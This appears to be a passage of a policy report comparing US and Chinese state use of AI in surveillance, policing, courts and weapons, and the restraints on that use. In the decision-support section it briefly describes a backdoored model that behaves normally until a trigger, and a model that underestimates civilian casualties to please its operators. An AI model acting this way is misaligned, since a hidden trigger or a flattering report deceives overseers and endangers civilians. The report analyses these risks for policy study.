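Outsiders know most about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a Berlin security company reverse engineered the phone app that officers use to send data to the platform and receive orders from it, reading the source code and recreating many of the app's screens. The company had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so the analysis shows what the app required of officers but not how the central system processed the data they sent.

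The platform links each person's data to a national identity number. Officers enter details such as height, blood type, car color, bank account and relatives abroad, and the central system adds the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. The app flags 36 types of person for attention and 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many VPNs. It also treats "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious. When the platform detects something unusual, such as high electricity use or a phone registered to someone else, it assigns an officer to investigate and report back. It also scores officials on how well they complete these tasks.

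Much of this required no machine learning. As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, many alerts came from simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to another person. Rules this broad flag many harmless people. According to Chinese government files leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Within days, officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

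The app dates from November 2017, so the platform may work differently now. The app is still strong evidence that crude surveillance software can do great harm if the police have the power to act on whatever it produces. The builder, China Electronics Technology Group, is also a leading supplier of AI to the PLA.

### Language models in police stations, courts and prisons

Newer systems use language models to interpret the records. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek's models to their platforms, often to assess risk, dispatch officers and analyze data. One county bureau in Gansu province said its version could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage. An announcement may mean only that an office has installed a chatbot, and local officials gain credit for following national policy.

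Prosecutors have gone further, using Shanghai's "206 System" to help decide whether to arrest a suspect or suspend a sentence. The system, developed by the voice recognition company iFlytek and launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended, but not what data or method it used or how accurate it was. A newer Shanghai system, which includes DeepSeek, also checks prosecutors' decisions. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form. Agreeing with the model is less work, so the form is likely to increase prosecutors' automation bias, which is also seen in military systems.

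A prison in Guangzhou introduced a face recognition roll call that flags inmates who look angry, so that a psychologist can intervene. People show anger in different ways, so the system can misread an inmate, who has almost no means of challenging the result. Fujian province's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles from inmates' communications, family background and risk reports.

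### Censorship and the monitoring of opinion

Software now does much of China's online censorship, scanning posts, flagging likely violations and deleting banned material within seconds. Companies must police their own users, which creates demand for cheaper tools, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship software to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements and concluded that companies still need human reviewers for satire, coded language and political judgments that change from week to week. They also tested Chinese language models with 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship at several layers of the systems.

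Minority-language models are the clearest case of the Chinese state steering research in this area. The state is paying for models of Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages. Companies would probably not have built good models for these languages for profit, because the markets are small, which makes this stronger evidence of steering than most of the surveillance record.

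The results so far seem limited. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in mid-2026 requires authorities to detect and report threats to unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that AI cannot yet do all the policing the law requires. Models in their tests still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. That shows a gap in the models' own filters, but a police system trained on state data could be better at detecting such speech than a public chatbot is at refusing to write it.

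Some research for the police serves purposes that most countries would accept. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, 2026) describes researchers linked to law enforcement who collected material from hidden Chinese-language sites and built tools to classify it. A classifier that detects drug sales can be retrained to detect political speech, so readers cannot tell from the method alone how the police will use it.

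American AI companies occasionally see Chinese officials' plans because some officials use American chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared transport bookings with police records to predict the arrival of people the police considered dangerous. Another user wanted publicity material for a tool to search foreign social media for political and religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used either tool.

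OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that other users, whose vocabulary suggested links to the public security system, asked ChatGPT for risk assessments of protests and of crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked it to design software that would automatically collect and store posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

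In the most detailed case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics. These included filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, posting a fake obituary of one critic, and posing as American immigration officers to frighten another. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on it, so the refusal had not stopped the campaign.

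OpenAI's investigators found online posts that matched several of these claims, including a rare hashtag and a website, but could not verify the rest. The user had reason to make the unit look busy. Even so, according to one report, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of individuals was probably more effective, since a threat can work even if only its target reads it.

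OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for what it calls democratic AI, so it has an interest in publicizing these cases. It also sees only a small part of the activity. The same user claimed that provincial teams had tried DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models on their own computers, where no company could observe the teams or ban them.

### American federal and local systems

Immigration enforcement is the closest American counterpart to China's linked police databases. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform to help officials choose whom to deport, follow each case and record who has left the country. Data from other agencies makes such a platform more useful. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. A federal judge found the transfer illegal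 that November and blocked further transfers.

ICE officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases. The news site 404 Media revealed it in June 2025 from leaked emails. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, later said that ICE officials had described a match as definitive, and that officers could ignore a birth certificate if the app's result contradicted it. If his account is right, ICE officers were expected to trust the app much as police in Xinjiang were expected to trust their software.

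Local rules on face recognition vary widely. San Francisco banned its city agencies from using it in 2019. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and a 2024 settlement bars the city's police from arresting anyone based on a match alone. Neither rule applies to federal officers or to police in other cities.

License plate readers cover much more of the country. A camera photographs each passing car, and software reads the plate, records the time and place, and checks the plate against a list of wanted vehicles. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Flock Safety, a private company, has these cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include shops and homeowners' associations, which own the data and often share it with the police. Officers have to give a reason for each search,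 but many give one too vague for a useful audit. Federal agencies have also obtained data through informal arrangements with local police, which can get around state laws.

Journalists and state officials exposed some of the abuses. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had used cameras across the country to search for a woman who'd had an abortion. That August, Illinois officials found that Flock had broken state law by letting the federal border agency see Illinois data, and the company paused its trial programs with federal agencies.

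US agencies can also buy location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information collected by phone apps, and agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover purchases. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that three of its agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought such data. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a warrant, but the Senate never voted on it.

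The American government has also used AI to watch political speech. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. In September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the wider campaign to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics violated the First Amendment.

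### What each use rewards

These uses reward different technical work, and the two countries overlap more than their politics would suggest.

| Technical goal | Use in China | Use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people at a distance | Street cameras, gait recognition | Police searches of security footage |
| Linking records | IJOP, city brains, the 206 System | ImmigrationOS, tax and purchased data |
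| Following movements | Phones, identity cards, checkpoints | License plate readers, phone location data |
| Predicting behavior | Warnings about protests and travelers | Risk scores for defendants |
| Classifying speech | Censorship, minority-language monitoring | Visa checks on social media |

Identifying people at a distance favors computer vision that works with blurred, dark or partly covered images. Linking records favors software that can tell whether two records with different spellings or addresses belong to the same person. A wrong link can do more harm than a poor image because it attaches one person's history to another. Classifying speech favors language models that can interpret slang, pictures and languages with few speakers.

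Predicting dissent is the hardest of these to do well. Protests are rare, so most people a system flags would never have joined one. The police also have trouble learning from mistakes, because if they detain everyone on the list and no protest follows, they can credit the software even if nobody had planned a protest. A system trained on past detentions will predict whom the police are likely to detain rather than who is dangerous. American risk scores have a similar problem, because arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

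Governments in both countries gain a great deal from linking ordinary databases, which requires little advanced AI. A state could therefore give surveillance very high priority without changing what its best laboratories study. Computer vision and minority-language models are the exceptions, because police needs in those fields overlap with hard research problems.

### The cross-regime study

Sania and colleagues examined whether the features that make such systems dangerous depend on the type of regime. They expected large differences between democracies and autocracies. From investigations, audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and interviews, they compared six systems in six countries:

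| System | Country and regime | Purpose | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States, liberal democracy | Tracking vehicles | Expanding |
| Face recognition vans | Britain, electoral democracy | Finding people on watchlists | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
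| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Expanding |
| IJOP | China, closed autocracy | Policing Xinjiang | Expanding |

They followed each system through ten lifecycle stages:

1. Ideation: who wanted the system, and why
2. Mandate and legitimization: how officials justified it to the public
3. Procurement and partnership: who paid for it and supplied it
4. Design and development: who built it, with what data and models
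5. Technical integration: which other systems it connects to
6. Testing: who evaluated it, and how well it performed
7. Operational rollout: how it entered service
8. Oversight: which audits, courts or reviewers monitor it
9. Safeguards: what protections it contains, and whether users override them
10. Current state: how it has changed since

At each stage, Sania and colleagues looked for features that support six authoritarian practices: expanding the power to coerce, weakening accountability, keeping safeguards only for show, controlling information, repressing people in advance, and excluding particular groups. They found such features in every country they studied, including merged databases, legal gaps and users who ignored the rules. Flock's vague search logs resemble Lavender's human checks, in which analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male. They conclude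 that the features do not correspond closely to regime type.

That limited conclusion is sound, and it rules out the idea that only autocracies build systems suited to repression. However, the researchers chose systems already known for surveillance, policing or similar uses, so it is unsurprising that all six had worrying features. One system also cannot represent a whole country, and the study covered only one from each. Flock belongs to a private company, and a study of ICE's platforms might have found much more central control.

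The examples in their results also follow regime type more closely than the conclusion suggests. All the examples of information control and preemptive repression come from Moscow and Xinjiang. Moscow police had used Sfera to detain at least 141 people over protests by 2022, and reportedly arrested past protesters before major holidays. The examples of safeguards that exist only for show come from the United States and Israel, perhaps because safeguards can only be found empty where a government has promised them.

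### Scale, remedies and minorities

By design, the study omits each system's size and what might limit the damage, and China and the United States differ substantially on both. Xinjiang's police collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities held up to a million people in camps. Nothing in the American record combines data collection and detention on that scale. A US license plate network can reveal where millions of people drive, but a match alone does not allow an officer to jail someone without access to a lawyer.

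Ethnic targeting is also more explicit in China. Most behaviors that the Xinjiang app flagged were not tied to a religion or ethnic group, but the app served a campaign against Turkic Muslims. Investigators have also found camera software there designed to recognize Uyghurs. American systems can discriminate without explicitly targeting an ethnic group. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, showed serious racial disparities. Immigration enforcement falls heavily on Latinos. In September 2025, the Supreme Court suspended an order that had barred agents around Los Angeles from stopping people based solely on their ethnicity, language, job and location.

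The clearest difference between the two countries is legal remedy, although American remedies are often slow and partial. A person detained through the Xinjiang platform had no right to a lawyer and no independent court to turn to. In the United States, Williams won new rules for Detroit's police, and judges have ruled against the transfer of tax data and the deportation of students for their views. But in 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS even though its maker would not reveal how it calculated the scores.

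Sania and colleagues studied six systems, and officials are known to have dismantled only one of them, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck. Tests had shown that it wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities more often than others and performed worse than the existing method. Amsterdam had published these results, so its officials could cite them when they abandoned the system, whereas Xinjiang's authorities have never published results for their system.

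## What laws, agreements and refusals show about restraint by states

Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck after its published tests went badly, but states hold back AI for other reasons too. The main sources of restraint differ in how easily someone can remove them:

- A law binds officials until the legislature changes it or the courts stop enforcing it.
- A military policy lasts until a minister rewrites or waives it.
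- A treaty binds the states that join, though inspecting another army's software is much harder than counting its missiles.
- A company can refuse to sell, but the state may find another supplier or punish the company.
- Public anger can make a use of AI too costly, sometimes even in an autocracy.
- Rulers may hold back a system because they fear losing control of it.

A published limit is good evidence of restraint only if it stops the state from doing something it could do and would otherwise want to do. Many limits in both countries do not meet that standard, or nobody outside government can tell whether they do.

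### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets a person has selected. Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) lists further requirements: a weapon must work as intended, stay within a set area, allow a person to stop it, and resist enemy attempts to manipulate it.

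The directive doesn't ban any weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the new version came out. It also doesn't define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association points out. A standard this loose is hard to violate, but there is a case for leaving the word open, because a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship needs less human judgment than a drone hunting fighters in a town.

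The directive's strictest requirement is that senior officials review and approve most fully autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. Either no program had met the conditions for one, or those that did had received waivers, which the deputy secretary can grant for "urgent military need". The directive may have discouraged some proposals before review, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a weapon in its first seven years.

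### Why the directive leaves out decision support

The directive covers what a weapon does after someone activates it. With Maven, a person orders the strike, so the software counts as a source of information, however much it influenced the choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officials wrongly assume the person making the final decision is exercising independent judgment, when the software has already determined which options that person sees. An officer who receives a ranked list of ten targets is unlikely to ask about a nearby school that the list omits.

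They also describe failures that ordinary software testing may miss. Someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular signal appears. A model could also underestimate civilian casualties because its operators seem to want the strike. Researchers have observed such behavior in experiments with frontier models, but not in military operations.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. The Pentagon would then name an accountable person for each attack, require careful human review of every AI-generated target, and keep readable records of the system's reasoning. The reviews would slow a campaign only modestly if the targets were fixed and prepared in advance. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours of work, which 21 people could do in an eight-hour shift. But a ten-minute review would take too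 long if the target were a missile launcher about to drive away.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead favors tighter definitions, because officials and critics use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things. Tighter definitions would help, but they would still leave out Maven unless the Pentagon also widened the directive's scope.

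### How Pentagon policy changed in 2026

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Hegseth directed the Department of War to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Vendors were to be able to deliver new models within 30 days of public release. He gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid a use that the law allows.

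The strategy also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though it allows waivers of up to a year. But it bars agencies from using AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance, and orders research on keeping AI reliable and controllable.

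The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned contractors that the update might radically change American policy. Gallego feared that the short deadline would weaken testing. He argued that enemies might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded weapon to make an ally close its bases to American forces. That risk gives even a government indifferent to foreign civilians a selfish reason for restraint. The deadline passed on September 3, but no updated directive appears to have been published by early December.

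A Senate defense bill would write parts of the directive into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill has cleared a Senate panel. If it passes, Hegseth and his successors could no longer remove those parts by memo.

The Pentagon told NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it and allows weapons that choose their own targets after activation. The Joint Chiefs revised their targeting doctrine in June. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the new text keeps the rule that humans initiate action, but raises the possibility of AI later initiating it under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet relaying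 Western reports, so its wording may be unreliable.

Even the existing safeguards lack staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed, nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and the main coordinating council had not met for months. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was requesting record sums for drones and planning its Autonomous Warfare Command.

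### Anthropic's two conditions

The clearest refusal by an American company came from Anthropic. Its usage restrictions once ran to 25 pages, according to a New York Times report summarized in ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), but the company gave up most of them during negotiations with the Pentagon. It kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon from a court opinion. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products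 removed within 180 days, though US forces were already using Claude in the war with Iran.

The Pentagon argued that a military cannot depend on a supplier that might interfere with a system it needs in a war. It also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's supporters can reply that companies routinely set terms of sale and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. But Hegseth went beyond ending a contract by barring other defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

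"Any lawful use" matters most where the law is permissive. For example, an AI model could combine the location data that federal agencies buy without a warrant into profiles of millions of people. Anthropic's condition might forbid that even if a court allowed it. Its condition on weapons is less clear, because the two sides could agree to exclude "fully autonomous weapons" but disagree about whether a particular drone was one.

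OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's deadline, and said the agreement contained similar limits, tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. A year earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of some uses, at least on paper, but did not keep frontier models away from the Pentagon.

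### Two court rulings and a reversed order

The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In late August a federal judge in California ruled one of the designations illegal. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

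The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block authorized uses, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work.

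On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to accept it because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a prediction.

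The government has not acted consistently on its own warning. In mid-July, ChinaTechNews reports, the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1. About a month later, it said they did not have to do so immediately, though the outcome of the lawsuits could change that. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, also kept testing Anthropic's Mythos for attack and defense. A former official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". These exceptions suggest that officials found Claude too useful to treat as an urgent danger.

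The dispute is mixed evidence about restraint. An American company publicly refused the military, took it to court twice and won once. But the company also lost business, and the government punished it for its contract terms using a law that Congress wrote to keep dangerous products out of government systems.

### The weapons China would ban

China told a UN meeting in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose a ban on developing them. Its position paper that month also defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would cover very little. To qualify, a weapon must have five features:

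**banned weapon = lethal + no human control at any stage + impossible to stop + indiscriminate + able to learn beyond human expectations**

The proposed ban would not cover a drone that selects and kills people without human approval if its operator could call it back, or if it attacked only soldiers and so was not indiscriminate. Weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are already illegal under the laws of war, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so the proposal would place almost no new limits on the PLA.

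In a 2022 paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have much the same five features, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control but could be highly autonomous. A broader 2021 paper on military AI calls for human control of weapons and warns countries against using AI to seek absolute military advantage. These papers state principles but do not describe a review process, name the officials responsible or specify what a PLA unit must test.

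Directive 3000.09 is more specific than any of them, which makes it easier to check. China may have stricter rules that it keeps secret, but those would not reassure other countries. The American policy also bans nothing, so neither government has publicly ruled out a weapon that its armed forces are known to want.

### The Party's command of the army

The Communist Party has its own reason to limit autonomous weapons, which is to protect its control of the military. Xi Jinping chairs the commission that commands the PLA, and political commissars share authority with military commanders in its units. Party committees make the major decisions. A weapon that chose its own targets would act outside this system, and software that officers could reprogram might threaten the leadership.

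This kind of restraint is likely to be strongest where a mistake could endanger the leaders, such as in nuclear forces. It offers much less protection to people in Tibet or Xinjiang, whom the Party regards as a possible source of danger. It might also encourage some uses of AI, because leaders who distrust their officers may prefer a program that they control from Beijing. (Why rulers delegate, and when they don't, is a question for theory.)

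Public anger has occasionally limited surveillance in China. In June 2022, officials in Henan province switched the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people to red, mostly to stop them from traveling to protest about frozen bank deposits. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Beijing could blame local officials without giving up any of its own power, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if the leadership ordered the same thing.

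### China's domestic rules on AI

China regulated public chatbots earlier and more strictly than the United States. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures also ban content that undermines state power or national unity and require generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

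A technical standard from February 2024 turned these duties into tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

The list of 31 risks mixes censorship with consumer protection. It includes subversion and separatism, but also discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. One way to separate political control from safety is to ask whether a government with no interest in silencing critics would want the same rule. Most such governments would want a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but not to refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Compliance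 with the standard is weak evidence of safety, because a model with excellent scores on political questions may still help someone make a weapon.

China's censorship system may nevertheless help it regulate real hazards later. Regulators already know which companies offer chatbots, can demand tests before release, and can take a product offline. Some newer rules have little to do with politics. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. Draft rules from December 2025 would require a human to take over when a user tells a companion chatbot that they intend to kill themselves.

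Chinese officials also discuss frontier risks. In April 2025 Xi told the Party's leaders that AI brings unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That September, a government-backed safety framework covered the use of AI to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. But the framework is only guidance, and the binding rules do little to address either danger. They also exempt AI that a company or agency does not offer to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal models or most police and military systems.

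China's rules on face recognition also restrain shops and landlords far more than they restrain the police. Regulations in force since June 2025 require companies to justify their use of the technology and offer alternatives, but they allow cameras in public places when public security requires them.

The United States has no comparable federal system for approving chatbots. In August 2026, the Trump administration and AI companies discussed a review of new models for risks involving biological weapons, classified systems and nuclear communications, according to ChinaTechNews. The plan exempted open models, although anyone can alter them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans. The administration has tried to challenge state laws of this kind. Washington also sets political conditions for models, refusing to buy those it considers ideologically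 biased. Companies may still sell these models to other customers, whereas Beijing's conditions apply to any chatbot the Chinese public can use.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that developers would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, although foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft could hold back some systems, but the exemptions for apps and published models suggest that the Chinese government cares more about protecting its technology than about preventing harm. The United States also restricted foreigners' access to Mythos, both because it worried about hacking and because it wanted to keep an advantage.

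### What a Chinese company can refuse

Chinese companies can decline to work with the military, and many civilian firms never bid for military contracts. Some have publicly opposed military uses of their products. The drone maker DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in 2022 to keep its products out of combat. That year Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and other robot makers in pledging not to put weapons on general-purpose robots. In a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, however, the PLA used a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the military, and the PLA could have bought the robot from a retailer.

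Foreign customers can also give a Chinese company a reason to refuse. In 2020 researchers found that Alibaba's cloud business had offered software that could identify Uyghurs. Alibaba said it was dismayed and removed ethnic labels from its products. Nobody outside the company could confirm what it did for police customers.

Chinese companies would find it much harder to refuse a direct order. The National Intelligence Law requires cooperation, courts answer to the Party, and executives remember what happened to Jack Ma. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have set conditions on the PLA's use of its models and then sued over them. This does not prove that Chinese companies always comply, since they may negotiate in private and censors could keep a dispute out of the news. But without a known case, the public cannot learn from a dispute the way Americans learned from Anthropic's.

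Developers in either country give up most of their power to refuse particular uses of a model when they publish its weights. The license for DeepSeek's early models prohibited military use, but the company released R1 in January 2025 under a license with no such condition. The old condition would have been hard to enforce. Meta's license for Llama also barred military use, yet journalists found in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work.

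### Nuclear weapons, summits and the United Nations

In the most important joint commitment, Biden and Xi affirmed in Peru on November 16, 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had made such a statement with the United States. The two leaders did not define human control or set up a way to verify it. The statement also covers only the decision itself, so software could still produce the warning that leads a president to launch.

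The leaders also gave up little by making the commitment, because neither was known to want to hand over that decision. It is still useful, because a general or contractor who proposed automating a launch would have to explain why the proposal did not break the leader's promise.

NSPM-11 has since revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from removing humans from critical steps in a president's nuclear decisions. A defense law from December 2024, which a president can't revoke by memo, still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out such decisions.

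Broader agreements show no steady difference between the two states:

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit on military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed the call to action | Endorsed the call to action |
| UN General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Yes | Abstained |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed the blueprint | Declined |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Joined | Joined |
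| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | No | Abstained |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

None of these documents was binding. In 2023 and 2024 the United States supported more of them than China did, and it also led a separate declaration on responsible military AI that China did not join. That difference had disappeared by 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration. China's position barely changed over these years, while the American position changed with the administration. Regime type does not seem to explain the votes, because the United States switched sides without a change of regime.

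Some other governments want a stronger standard. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is closer to the American phrase. Democracies therefore disagree about how much control to promise.

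On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked the decision. China can support a ban and still keep most of its weapons outside it if the text keeps China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

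Direct talks have produced less. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. In 2026 Trump and Xi put AI on the agenda of their own meetings. Leaders can make commitments that the officials in Geneva could not, but discussing AI does not restrain either state unless it leads to such a commitment.

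### Testing the claim of weaker Chinese restraint

The claim that China shows less restraint has different support in different areas:

| Area | United States | China | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Detailed policy, open to waivers | Supports a ban that would cover very little | Some on paper, none from known conduct |
| Decision support | Used in war with no specific directive | Being bought, with no public rule | None |
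| Nuclear decisions | Joint statement and a domestic law | Joint statement | Slight |
| Surveillance at home | Courts and local laws, with large gaps | Rules bind companies more than police | Strong |
| Public chatbots | Few federal requirements | Tests and registration before release | Evidence against it, though much of the control is political |
| Refusals by companies | Public, with some protection from courts | Possible, but mostly quiet | Strong for companies' freedom, weak for what the military does |

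There is less evidence of what states actually do than the table may suggest, because a state that holds back a weapon seldom announces it. Neither the Pentagon nor the PLA has publicly canceled a working autonomous weapon after a failed safety review and let outsiders see the results, which would be convincing evidence of restraint. The comparison is firmer for domestic surveillance, because American judges have ordered agencies to stop particular uses of data, while no Chinese court is known to have done the same to the Ministry of Public Security.

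## What tests of models and developers' practices show about safety

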